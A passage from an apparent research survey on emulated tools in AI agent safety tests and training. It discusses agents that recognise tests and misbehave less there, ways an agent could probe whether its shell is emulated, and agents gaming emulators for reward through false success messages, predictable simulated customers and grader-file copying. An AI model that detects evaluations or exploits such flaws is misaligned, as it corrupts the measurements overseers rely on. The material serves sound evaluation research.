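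A short calculation shows why that matters. Let $a$ be the share of tests that an agent recognises, $m_1$ its rate of misbehaviour in those tests, and $m_0$ its rate in the others. The test reports

$$m = a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0$$

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises as tests and 10% of the rest. If it recognises half of them, the reported rate is 6%. If its successor misbehaves at the same two rates but recognises 80% of the tests, the reported rate is 3.6%, and the successor looks much safer. Running more tests would make the 3.6% estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to the 10% rate in tests the agent doesn't recognise.

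An informal experiment suggests that the gap between the two rates can now be large. Peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured how often models took a planted shortcut in a test environment. Telling the model, in one added line, that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% and Fable 5.1's from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

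Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it tested only one altered line in one environment. The model was also given an explicit statement, so it didn't have to infer anything from an emulator's flaws. But Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws. If that pattern holds more widely, tests that look like traps will increasingly measure how well agents recognize traps.

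### Fake shells for human intruders

Security researchers face the same problem with people. A honeypot, or decoy computer, is useful only while the intruder believes it is real, or at least keeps using it. An intruder might break out of a real decoy and misuse the machine it runs on, which Ragsdale and Boppana give as a reason to emulate one. An emulated shell only produces text, so it gives the intruder no machine to misuse unless other software executes that text.

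McKee and Noever demonstrated ten such deceptions with ChatGPT in 2023, including a network scan, a flood attack and a file with a falsified date. They note that intruders may quickly spot decoys whose contents never change or whose files don't work, and that a language model can at least respond to whatever the intruder does. They judge a decoy's usefulness by whether it delays an attacker. They didn't test whether people could tell ChatGPT's output from a real machine's, so the demonstrations show that it could produce plausible screens, but not that an intruder would believe them. If the chatbot dropped its role to refuse a command, it would end the deception at once.

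Ragsdale and Boppana observe that earlier language-model honeypots were mainly designed to give plausible or engaging responses, while their own models are meant to predict exactly what a particular machine would do. Their comparisons measure how closely the text matches real output, not whether it fools people. Inaccurate output can still fool an intruder. Someone who lists an unfamiliar folder doesn't know what it should contain, so an invented listing works as well as a correct one. But a wrong answer to simple arithmetic would immediately reveal the decoy.

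An intruder who suspects a decoy can also test for one by asking the shell for the checksum of a long random text. A checksum is a short code computed from every character. A real machine gets it right instantly, but a language model without a calculator will almost certainly get it wrong, and the intruder can check the answer on another computer. An agent in a safety test usually has no other computer, but it could compress a file, unpack it and check whether the contents are unchanged. Nothing in the audits above suggests that agents routinely run such tests. They mostly seem to notice odd users and overly tidy projects without deliberate probing.

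### False alarms and missed risks

A test with emulated tools can report a danger that doesn't exist or miss a real one. The two errors have different causes, and reducing one can increase the other.

False alarms often begin with an impossible output from the emulator. For example, the emulator might list a folder as browser cache and show only temporary files in it. After the agent deletes the folder, the emulator, steering towards a disaster, might report that the user's thesis was in it. A judge that reads the whole transcript sees a destroyed thesis, even though the agent checked the folder and acted sensibly. Similarly, an agent's truthful report to the user can look like a lie if the emulator confirms that a deletion freed 12 gigabytes but later shows the disk as full as before.

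To find such cases, a reviewer can hide everything after the agent's action and ask whether a careful person would have done the same with the information available. This also keeps the reviewer from excusing too much. If the agent deleted the folder without looking inside, it was careless, even though the emulator only made up the thesis afterwards. A developer who has a suitable container can also recreate the files and run the agent's commands on them to see whether the damage would really have happened.

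Bloom's judge can score transcripts for being unrealistic or invalid, so that researchers can discard the worst. When Gupta and colleagues tried this on 150 two-turn conversations testing whether Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself, the measured rate of self-preference rose slightly, because the behaviour tended to appear less in the unrealistic conversations. Such short conversations are weak evidence about long sessions with emulated tools, where contradictions have more time to build up.

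Missed risks are harder to find, because reviewers have no reason to look at a transcript in which nothing happens. A test can miss a risk because the agent recognizes the test or never notices the lure. Emulators can also leave out details that lead agents to cause harm on real systems. On Linux, deleting a log file that a running program still has open doesn't free any space until the program closes it. An emulator might well report the space as free, and the agent would stop there without doing any harm. On a real machine, the agent would see that the disk was still full and might delete old_project next.

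An emulator that rejects valid commands can hide risks too. If it returns a false permission error when the agent tries to delete the research data, the session may end without any damage, and a lenient judge may not count the attempt. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the broader limit that Bloom can't capture behaviour that depends on real consequences, such as changes to actual files or people's reactions.

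Even a perfect score supports only a narrow conclusion. Suppose an agent does nothing harmful in 300 independent sessions. If its true rate of harm were 1%, the chance of seeing no harm would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so a developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. But that limit applies only to sessions drawn from the same emulator and scenarios, and to an agent that behaves as it did in the test. It doesn't cover details of real systems that the emulator may miss, such as a log file that a running program still has open.

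## Training agents on emulated tools

Unlike a safety test, training changes the agent, so the agent can learn bad habits from an emulator's mistakes. Developers train agents on emulated tools in two ways. In imitation, the agent learns to copy finished episodes in which a language model wrote the tool responses. In reinforcement learning, the agent sends its own commands to an emulator and learns from rewards. *CM2* (2026), a paper on rewards for tool-using agents, calls emulation by language models the dominant way of extending reinforcement learning to tool use.

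### Copying emulated episodes

Li and colleagues, who replaced OfficeBench's programs with o4-mini, also had language models write whole episodes for an agent to copy. Their system, Simia, works like this:

1. A model checks a small set of existing episodes and discards any that are incomplete, illogical or badly formatted.
2. GPT-5 or o4-mini reads one of these episodes, with the list of tools and rules, and writes a new one in a single response. It writes the user's request, the agent's reasoning and commands, and the tools' replies.
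3. A program repairs small formatting errors and discards episodes that call tools not on the list.
4. The agent trains to predict only the agent's turns, given everything that came before them.

Simia used 76 OfficeBench episodes, each with one application, to produce 30,000 episodes that each had several. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on these 30,000 raised its average score on tasks with two or three applications from 19.2% to 42.6%. It scored 25.9% when trained on the 76 originals. When Li and colleagues compared equal numbers of real and emulated episodes, the results on OfficeBench were about the same, so the advantage came mostly from the larger number of episodes.

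In Simia's second step, one model writes both the commands and the replies, so the replies may suit whatever the agent was about to do. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) separated the two jobs. The team started with the names of 12 domains, such as finance and travel, and had language models invent 65 applications with 1,062 tools, and then tasks that needed those tools. One copy of the model GLM-5.1 acted as a teacher and tried to solve each task. Another copy emulated the tools, with access to the task and the earlier calls to the same application. A program checked the form of each response, and a judge checked it against the history and sent contradictions back for revision. Another judge then removed failed episodes, leaving 13,506.

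Lee and colleagues tested the trained agents on AppWorld, a set of nine working applications with 457 tools, none of which had appeared in training. Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 25.2% to 74.5% on the normal tasks and from 15.4% to 65.4% on the harder ones. This closed most of the gap with the teacher model it was copying, which scored 86.5% and 81.9%.

To test how much the emulator's consistency mattered, Lee and colleagues repeated the process with an emulator that saw only the current call. If the teacher removed an item from a shopping cart, the item could reappear in the next listing. An agent trained on these episodes still scored 58.7% on the normal tasks, achieving about two thirds of the full improvement. Much of what it learned must therefore have come from the teacher's general way of working, such as how to read a tool's description or which call to make first. Consistent emulation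 did better in all 28 comparisons, by 3.1 to 26.8 points on AppWorld.

The better emulator also made mistakes. A judge examined 26,716 responses from 1,000 of the accepted episodes and found 96.0% valid, which leaves about one invalid response per episode. Among 469 calls whose correct result depended on an earlier change, 88.7% of the responses were valid. These errors probably do little harm in imitation training, because the agent learns only how the teacher reacted to a wrong reply, and that reaction is usually sensible.

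Training on a narrow set of examples may do more damage. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on Simia's OfficeBench episodes, its score on AppWorld's normal tasks fell from 25.2% to 1.6%. They suggest that the episodes covered too few applications. The format may also have contributed, since AppWorld expects commands as Python code and Lee and colleagues had prepared examples in that form for their own agents. In a separate experiment, spreading the same number of episodes (3,524) over twelve domains instead of three raised the combined score on AppWorld and OfficeBench from 62.5% to 67.7%.

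### Practising inside an emulator

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from rewards instead of copying a teacher. It makes several attempts at each task while the emulator responds to its commands, and a judge or a checking program assigns each attempt a reward.

Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each attempt with the others on the same task. For attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$, a common version computes

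$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, then $\bar{r}$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 fail, or all 16 succeed, no attempt is better than average and the agent learns nothing from the task.

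An emulator's mistakes matter more in reinforcement learning than in imitation learning. The agent's own choices determine which responses it sees, and training reinforces any command that leads to reward, including one that succeeds only because the emulator's output was wrong.

Li and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B by imitation and then gave it 64 rounds of reinforcement learning on OfficeBench tasks that use one application. o4-mini wrote the tool responses. After each attempt, it also read the transcript and gave a reward of 1 or 0. They instructed it not to accept the agent's claim to have finished. For comparison, they trained another copy of the agent in the real OfficeBench.

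The agent scored higher on office tasks after practising in the emulated environment than in the real one. On two-application tasks, it scored 57.8% after imitation alone, 60.8% after practising in the real environment and 64.7% after practising in the emulated one. On three-application tasks, the scores were 27.3%, 28.6% and 34.5%.

The lead is small, though. Almost all the two-application scores are multiples of 1/51, which suggests a test of 51 tasks and a difference of two tasks between the two environments. The three-application result is somewhat firmer, because the agent trained in the emulated environment stayed ahead throughout training. The emulator's prompt also included the data files for each task, so the experiment doesn't show that an emulator could do as well if it had to invent the contents of the calendar. On τ²-Bench, a set of customer service tasks, reinforcement learning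 in an emulator raised Qwen3-8B's average only from 49.3% to 51.0%.

### Helpful error messages

Li and colleagues were surprised that the emulator did better, and they offer an example to explain why. When a command failed in the real OfficeBench, the agent saw a short, fixed message. The emulator instead described the problem, for instance that a proposed time overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent adjusted its plan and earned the reward. The emulator gave such descriptions partly because its prompt asked for an observation "explaining success or failure".

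Fuller failure messages could help because GRPO compares the rewards of a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose a bare message leaves the agent guessing and all 16 attempts fail. Their rewards are equal, so the agent learns nothing from them. If a fuller message lets four attempts succeed, training can reinforce those four.

The emulator also makes an error when it prints a message that the real application never would. The agent may learn to check for conflicts before it books a meeting, which is useful anywhere. Or it may learn to try a time, wait for an explanation and try again, which fails when the application doesn't give explanations. If the calendar contained no lunch break, the emulator also invented a constraint, much as GPT-5.2 invented a deadline for product returns.

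The agent's scores on the real OfficeBench suggest that it learned more of the useful habit than the useless one. But the explanation is based on one example. Li and colleagues could have tested it by limiting the emulator to OfficeBench's own messages and retraining the agent, but they report no such experiment.

### An emulator that looks up past sessions

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, argue that an agent can train in an environment that isn't perfectly realistic, as long as the responses it gets are varied and informative and follow sensibly from its actions. Their system, DreamGym, is built around an emulator they call an experience model. They trained the emulator from Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, on recorded sessions to which another model had added explanations of why each action led to its result.

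The experience model writes a web page's content instead of its code, such as a plain list of products after a search in an online shop. It also assigns the reward, which is 1 if the agent has completed the task at the end and 0 otherwise.

Before each response, DreamGym searches its replay buffer, a store of past steps, for those most similar to the current situation and adds them to the prompt. The buffer starts with recordings of real sessions, and DreamGym later adds the agent's emulated sessions. This keeps the examples relevant as the agent changes, but it also allows an invented response to influence later ones. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, removing the buffer lowered the agent's success rate from 63.9% to 59.2%. Removing the emulator's written reasoning lowered it to 55.8%.

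DreamGym also generates tasks. It looks for tasks with a high variance of reward over $n$ attempts:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar{r})^2$$

If every reward is 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of the attempts succeed, the variance of the rewards is $p(1-p)$. It is largest, at 0.25, when half the attempts succeed, and zero when all or none do. The model then writes harder variations of the high-variance tasks. Without these variations, the agent's WebShop score was 57.3%.

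The next table shows success rates for a Llama-3.1-8B agent trained with GRPO. WebArena is a set of realistic websites that are slow to run and hard to reset between attempts.

| Test | 80,000 real steps | DreamGym only | DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 65.0% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| ALFWorld | 70.9% | 66.3% | 75.9% |
| WebArena | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.7% |

On WebShop and ALFWorld, agents trained only in DreamGym did worse than agents trained in the real environments in 10 of 12 comparisons, by as much as 8.8 points. The comparisons covered three agent models and two training methods. Chen and colleagues describe the two kinds of training as on a par, which is a little generous. Training in DreamGym and then briefly in the real environment worked better, beating full real training in 9 of the 12 comparisons with a sixteenth of the real steps.

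The DreamGym paper's text reports a success rate above 30% on WebArena, but its results table gives 9.1 to 14.5%, so the 30% makes sense only as a relative improvement. DreamGym made training on WebArena more effective, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the tasks.

In the "DreamGym only" setup, the agent never practised on the real site, but the emulator was trained on recordings of it. The amount of data needed seems modest, since a WebShop agent reached a success rate above 50% using an emulator trained on 10,000 recorded steps. Skills also carried over between the two web environments, but an agent trained on web tasks did much worse in ALFWorld's simulated house.

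### A simulator that writes only the tasks

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, took the search for suitable tasks further and trained a model to write them. They call this model an environment simulator, but it writes tasks and not tool responses. Each task comes with a target answer, and the agent earns reward by matching it. The simulator's own reward depends on $\hat{p}$, the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds:

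$$R_{\text{env}} = \exp\left(-\beta(\hat{p}-0.5)^2\right)$$

Here $\beta$ controls how quickly the reward falls as the agent's success rate moves away from one half. A simulator that wrote only impossible tasks or only easy ones would earn little reward. During training, the agent's success rate on the generated tasks rose from 13.8% and then stayed mostly between 40% and 60%, while the tasks began to require longer answers.

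The 7-billion-parameter agent's average over five tests rose from 33.0% to 53.6%. Guo and colleagues report that training the simulator mattered, since the result was 12.3% better than with a simulator that wrote new tasks but never learned from the agent's performance. On ALFWorld, the agent improved from 14.2% to 54.5%. However, they divided ALFWorld's episodes into single steps and scored each separately, as they did with the turns of a function-calling test, so an agent's wrong move didn't affect later steps. The results therefore support training on tasks of medium difficulty, but provide little evidence about practising with emulated tools over a long session.

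### Four thousand emulated workplaces

*Qwen-AgentWorld* tested how much an emulator's quality matters in training. It used its larger emulator, which had learned from millions of recorded interactions, to train a separate agent for OpenClaw, an open-source platform where users give agents jobs such as scheduling, sorting email and managing files. The emulator's training had not included OpenClaw.

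The team extracted a starting state and a user request from each of a small number of real OpenClaw sessions, then varied both to make 4,000 emulated environments. Each environment included a written description of how a successful session should end. After reinforcement learning in these environments, the agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one OpenClaw test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another.

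With Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model, as the emulator, the agent scored 66.7 on the first test, a gain of 1.3 points, and 47.8 on the second, a loss of 0.1. Qwen3.6-Plus had scored about eight points lower than the larger emulator on AgentWorldBench. Two emulators are too few to establish how an emulator's accuracy affects training, but the result contrasts with that of Lee and colleagues, whose agent learned a great deal from an emulator with no memory. Their agent had a competent teacher to copy, whereas an agent in reinforcement learning learns only from the responses and the reward.

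### Deliberate faults and detailed starting states

An accurate emulator wasn't always enough. The same team trained another agent to use tools such as databases, file systems and the note-taking service Notion. The team used the larger emulator for training, with and without special instructions for each session, and then tested the agent on real tools.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
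| Before reinforcement learning | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Emulator without special instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Emulator with special instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

Many of the instructions called for deliberate faults. A service might fail occasionally, a batch operation might succeed for only some of its items, or a search might return only the first page of results. Suppose an agent has to count a company's unpaid invoices and the tool returns the first 20 of 55. The agent has to request the remaining pages instead of answering "20". A live service would produce some of these situations, but perhaps not often enough for the agent to learn from them.

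Deliberate faults, unlike an emulator's accidental mistakes, are ones that a real system could produce and that the agent can respond to correctly. If the emulator accidentally loses 35 invoices, the agent has no sensible way to recover them.

The special instructions also stated what the tools and data should look like at the end of a successful session. The team attributes the poor results without instructions to too little information about the environment, and it calls the starting state the bottleneck of emulated training. For example, an emulator that hasn't been given a company's invoices must invent some when the agent first asks about them, and the correct total then depends on what it invented. Since the instructions added both faults and information, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The gains were also uneven. In MCPMark, the agent improved by 19 points on database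 tasks but not at all on tasks involving the code-hosting site GitHub.

### Searching a fictional web

Emulated web search has another problem, which is that an emulator imitating a real search engine will make up plausible facts, and the agent may remember them as true. To avoid this, the team made every scenario fictional. In one, 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030. In another, the agent researches the smartphone market of 2029, which has real brands but made-up phone models.

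The team built 1,000 such worlds, each around a database of 300 to 500 rows. A program queried the database to get an answer, and a language model then wrote a question to match. The correct answer was therefore fixed before the agent's first search, and the emulator's later output couldn't change it. The agent couldn't answer from memory, so it had to search.

The final test was WideSearch, in which agents collect information from the real web and arrange it in tables. The score for table cells, which penalises both wrong and missing entries, rose from 34.0 to 50.3 for the smaller agent and from 70.1 to 74.0 for a much larger one. Within the first 60 rounds of training, the smaller agent reached 50.3 when trained in the fictional worlds, while a copy trained on a live search engine reached 45.6.

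Both copies cut their searches from about 5 per task to 3.5, but they differed in how often they opened full pages. The copy trained on fictional worlds went from 2.5 pages per task to 4.0, while the copy trained on live search dropped to 1.5. The team had instructed the emulator to write search results that "tease information without fully answering", so the agent had to open pages. The copy trained on live search learned that real search results often contain the answer.

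The second copy had, in a sense, the more accurate picture of search engines. The first had learned something false about them that happened to suit WideSearch, where an agent needs many details to fill a table. On quick factual questions, the same habit might only waste time. The two copies must also have practised on different questions, because no live engine could answer questions about the fictional worlds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of emulating the search engine. Sixty rounds may also be too few to show which copy would end up ahead.

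### An agent that emulates its own tools

In all the systems above that use reinforcement learning, the agent and the emulator or task-writer are separate models. Some evidence suggests that combining them could help. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained only to predict what environments would return also became a better agent. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%.

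In *EnvACE*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained one model to act as both the agent and the tool. The model writes a tool call, switches roles to write the tool's response, and then switches back to continue the task. They call this rehearsal. When the episode ends, every piece of text the model wrote in either role receives the same reward $R$. Training subtracts the average reward for that role, $\mu_{\text{role}}$, from $R$ and makes the text more likely if the result is positive.

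This reward doesn't directly encourage accurate emulation. If the model tries to change a flight booking with an invalid reservation number, an accurate response would be an error, and the task might fail. A false confirmation might let the task "succeed", and training would then make false confirmations more likely. Xu and colleagues tell the model to check the name and inputs of each call before writing a response, but these checks cover the form of the call, not whether a particular reservation exists. They also forbid explanations, suggestions and hints, so their emulator shouldn't give the kind of help that o4-mini gave in OfficeBench.

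The trained agents still improved. On τ²-Bench, an 8-billion-parameter agent scored 30.0% before training, 31.2% after ordinary GRPO and 36.7% after EnvACE. A version with separate models for the two roles reached 35.5%, so sharing one model accounts for only 1.2 points of the gain. Across three tests, the EnvACE agent averaged 32.9%, barely above the 31.9% for a similar-sized agent trained in environments written in code.

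The same comparison supports Lee and colleagues' finding about narrow training data. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained with Simia had the highest score on τ²-Bench's airline tasks, 51.0%, but scored 1.5% on multi-turn function-calling tasks, where the same model without that training scored 42.1%.

An agent that can emulate its tools can also simulate an action before taking it. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to change flights. The agent predicted that the system would reject the change and looked up the reservation instead, whereas other agents attempted the forbidden change.

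With two rehearsals per task, the score on τ²-Bench rose from 31.4% to 38.0%. Much of that gain may only make up for this experiment's more random sampling of the agent's actions. In the main experiment, which sampled less randomly, the agent scored 36.7% without rehearsing. More rehearsals raised the score to 40.6%. Xu and colleagues caution that a rehearsed response is a prediction, and that agents in areas such as finance should still check results on real systems.

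### What the final tests ran on

Almost all these studies trained agents on emulated tools but tested them on working ones.

| Study | Final test | What answered the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | OfficeBench, τ²-Bench | Running code; in τ²-Bench, a language model also played the customer |
| Lee and colleagues | AppWorld, OfficeBench | Running code |
| Chen and colleagues | WebShop, ALFWorld, WebArena | Running code |
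| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Tool Decathlon, MCPMark, WideSearch | Real tools and the real web |
| Guo and colleagues | ALFWorld and a function-calling test | No continuous session; separate steps or turns |
| Xu and colleagues | τ²-Bench | Running code, with a language model as the customer |

AppWorld tests agents on working tools, so they can't raise their scores there by exploiting the emulator they trained on. The gains therefore show that agents learned skills that carry over to working tools, even when the emulator made frequent mistakes. τ²-Bench also used working tools but still emulated the customers, so its results support this conclusion only for tool use.

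The tests don't show that training on an emulator is as good as training on the real system. A perfectly accurate emulator with the same tasks and rewards should give the same results as the real system, apart from chance, so emulated training can only do better if something differs. On OfficeBench, the emulator gave fuller error messages. On WideSearch, it gave less informative search results, and the questions were also different. On WebShop and ALFWorld, training on the real system usually worked slightly better.

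A final score also can't show everything an agent learned in the emulator. When the Qwen-AgentWorld team trained its agent without special instructions, the agent's score on Tool Decathlon fell from 32.4% to 31.5%. The emulator's responses may have been too inconsistent for the agent to learn much, or the agent may have learned tricks that earned reward in the emulator but didn't work on real tools. Either would produce the same drop, and only the training episodes could show which happened.

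## How agents exploit an emulator

Because training reinforces whatever earns reward, an agent can learn a trick that works only in an emulator without ever looking for one.

### A shortcut that works only in the emulator

Suppose an agent has two ways to do a task. An honest method succeeds 60% of the time, both in the emulator and on the real system. A shortcut succeeds 80% of the time in the emulator, which wrongly reports that it worked, and never succeeds on the real system. If the agent uses the shortcut in a share $p$ of its attempts, its success rates are

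$$\text{emulated} = 0.6(1-p) + 0.8p = 0.6 + 0.2p$$

$$\text{real} = 0.6(1-p)$$

| Share of attempts using the shortcut | Success in the emulator | Success on the real system |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 62% | 54% |
| 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 100% | 80% | 0% |

A developer who watches only the emulated score sees it rise steadily from 60% to 80%, while the agent's score on the real system falls by three points for every point it gains in the emulator.

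Training increases $p$. If 4 of the 16 attempts in a GRPO group use the shortcut, the average reward is about 0.65. The shortcut attempts earn 0.15 more than that on average, and the honest ones earn 0.05 less. Training therefore makes the honest method slightly less likely, even though it is the only one that works.

The agent first has to come across the shortcut. If a single adjustable number $\theta$ sets the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ that the agent chooses it, the emulated score changes with $\theta$ at the rate $0.2\,p(1-p)$, which is zero if the agent never tries the shortcut and tiny if it rarely does. But large training runs make rare discoveries likely. A run of 1,000 updates, each with 64 tasks and 8 attempts per task, contains 512,000 attempts, so the agent would find a shortcut that it tries once in 10,000 attempts about 50 times.

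If the honest method succeeds at rate $h$, the shortcut appears to succeed at rate $s$, and the agent takes the shortcut with probability $p$, the emulated score is $h + (s-h)p$. This rises with $p$ whenever $s$ is greater than $h$. On an easy task, where the honest method works 95% of the time, a shortcut that appears to work 80% of the time lowers the score. But when the honest method works only 5% of the time, taking the shortcut raises the score even if the emulator wrongly confirms just one attempt in ten. Agents are therefore most likely to exploit the emulator on tasks they can't yet do. Thaman saw a similar pattern with real tools, where models that almost never took shortcuts on standard tasks took them more often on harder versions.

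Some training systems could make this worse by adjusting the difficulty automatically. TRUSTEE, the system in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, makes tasks harder after any batch whose average reward exceeds 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. If undeserved successes push the average above 0.5, the agent gets harder tasks, on which the honest method does worse and a shortcut becomes more attractive by comparison. TRUSTEE also tightens its scoring criteria as difficulty rises, which may counteract the effect.

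### Why a good average is no protection

The bound on divergence assumes an error rate that holds for every command, but developers usually measure an emulator's average accuracy on recorded sessions. Suppose the command behind the shortcut makes up 0.1% of the recorded commands, and the emulator always gets it wrong but gets 99% of the others right. Its measured accuracy is 98.9%, so the flaw is easy to miss. If, after training, that command makes up half of what the agent types, the same emulator is right only 49.5% of the time.

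More generally, let $\varepsilon$ be the average error rate on the recordings. Suppose the trained agent reaches no situation more than $C$ times as often as it occurs in them. Then

$$\text{error rate in the agent's own sessions} \le C\varepsilon$$

In the example, $C$ is 500 and $\varepsilon$ is about 1.1%, so the limit is 550%, which guarantees nothing. A useful guarantee would require either a far lower error rate or some way to keep the agent close to the recordings.

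Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out during training. Suppose ten methods each succeed 60% of the time in reality, but in the emulator five succeed 50% of the time and the other five 70%. The emulator is exactly right on average, but training selects the five overrated methods, so the emulated score rises to 70% while the real success rate stays at 60%.

Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for learned reward models and judges in their survey of reward hacking. Strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. They add that exploiting this weakness often takes less computation than doing the task properly. Their argument concerns the model that assigns the score, but it also applies to an emulator, because the emulator's responses help determine whether the agent earns a reward.

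### The agent that put out fireballs

A well-known case of this comes from *World Models*, in which Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a scenario from the shooting game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across the room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent in a learned imitation of the game. To build the imitation, they recorded 10,000 rounds of random play, compressed each picture into 64 numbers, and trained a neural network to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The agent had only 1,088 adjustable numbers. They trained it by trying many variations of the agent and favouring those that survived longest in the imitation.

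In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in some rounds. When a fireball did start to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish. No movement has this effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such an agent usually ends up in situations very different from the network's training data, where the network's predictions are wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

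Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the imitation's temperature, which sets how random its predictions of the next moment are. They trained an agent at each setting and tested it on the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the imitation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so the agents with nearly perfect scores in the imitation had learned nothing useful. With randomness set to 1.15, the imitation was harder than the real game because fireballs moved unpredictably, and the agent scored higher in the real game than in training. A trick that depends on one exact response stops working when the response varies, but too much randomness left the agent with little to learn from.

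The vanishing fireballs are better evidence that optimising an agent leads it to find an emulator's errors than the most dramatic row in the table, which is for a temperature of 0.10. At that temperature, the emulated monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so the agent didn't have to find a flaw.

Scores from an emulator can also be misleading. A developer who chose the temperature with the highest emulated score would have picked 0.10, which produced the worst agent in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best setting because they had the real game to test on, which isn't possible for developers emulating software they can't run.

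Ha and Schmidhuber's agent could read the network's internal state, which they compare to seeing the memory of the game's engine. An agent in an emulated shell normally lacks this advantage and sees only text. The exception is a system such as EnvACE, in which a single model plays both the agent and the tool. Training adjusts the same parameters for both roles, so the agent and the tool can adapt to each other.

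### A predictable customer

Low randomness caused a similar problem in an experiment with an emulated customer. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains customer service agents with reinforcement learning. The agents' tools are ordinary code working on a real database, which rejects any change that breaks the business rules. A program computes the reward by comparing the database with the correct final version. The customer is the only part of the environment that a language model plays.

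They trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the customer, at a temperature of 0.1 for one copy and 1.0 for the other. They then tested both agents on τ²-Bench at different points in training, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 simulating the customer.

The agent trained with a low-temperature customer earned more reward in training, and sooner. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, this agent's score on retail tasks rose until around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. Its score stayed high with DeepSeek-V3.2, the customer it knew from training, so testing with that model alone would not have revealed the drop. The agent trained with a customer at a temperature of 1.0 earned less reward, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually passed the other agent's.

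Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking". They suggest that the agent learned phrasings that reliably drew extra hints or favourable replies from a predictable customer. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but also with the agent simply getting used to one customer's way of talking and handling others badly. Distinguishing the two would require checking whether the customer gave more hints or favourable replies in late conversations than in early ones.

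Either way, the agent couldn't earn its reward just by pleasing the customer, because the program checked the database. When it succeeded in training, it had actually changed the records, though for a customer who was unusually easy to deal with. Relying on an easy customer is a much milder problem than learning a shortcut that never works in reality. The experiment is evidence about emulated users and doesn't show that an agent would learn to exploit an emulated tool.

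It also raises a question about the paper's main result, a score of 79.5% on τ²-Bench. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both the agent's training and its final test, while many competing agents were tested with GPT-4.1 in that role. The agent did train at a temperature of 1.0, the setting that worked with an unfamiliar customer in the smaller experiment, but a test with GPT-4.1 as the customer would have settled the question.

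### Four routes through an emulated tool

No published experiment appears to have shown an agent learning to manipulate emulated tools for reward. This is weak evidence that agents don't learn to do so, because studies of training on emulated tools mostly report only final scores.

Thaman did measure exploits of real tools. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In 72% of the exploits, the model wrote out its reasons, often as if the shortcut were a legitimate solution. An agent that exploits an emulator might not write out any such reasons. To copy answers from a grader's folder, o3 had to find and read the file, but an agent that receives a false confirmation sees the same text as it would after a real success, so it may have nothing unusual to explain.

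An agent could gain undeserved reward from an emulated tool in at least four ways. The simplest is through a false success message. Suppose an agent has to cancel a hotel booking and makes up the confirmation number instead of looking it up. A real system would return an error. If the emulator replies that the booking is cancelled, a judge reading the transcript may reward the agent, and training will favour making up numbers, which takes fewer steps than looking them up.

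Emulators may be prone to this mistake because they are often given the task. TRUSTEE's prompt for emulated tools includes the user's ultimate goal, which helps keep the responses relevant but also makes it easy for the emulator to return whatever the goal requires. A stronger model rated 100 TRUSTEE sessions on six aspects and gave tool responses the lowest mark, 3.77 out of 5. Undeserved successes can be very common. In the house game ALFWorld, almost none of an agent's successes in a prompt-only emulator carried over to the real game. The agent had not trained in the emulator, so it benefited from the emulator's errors without having learned to seek them out.

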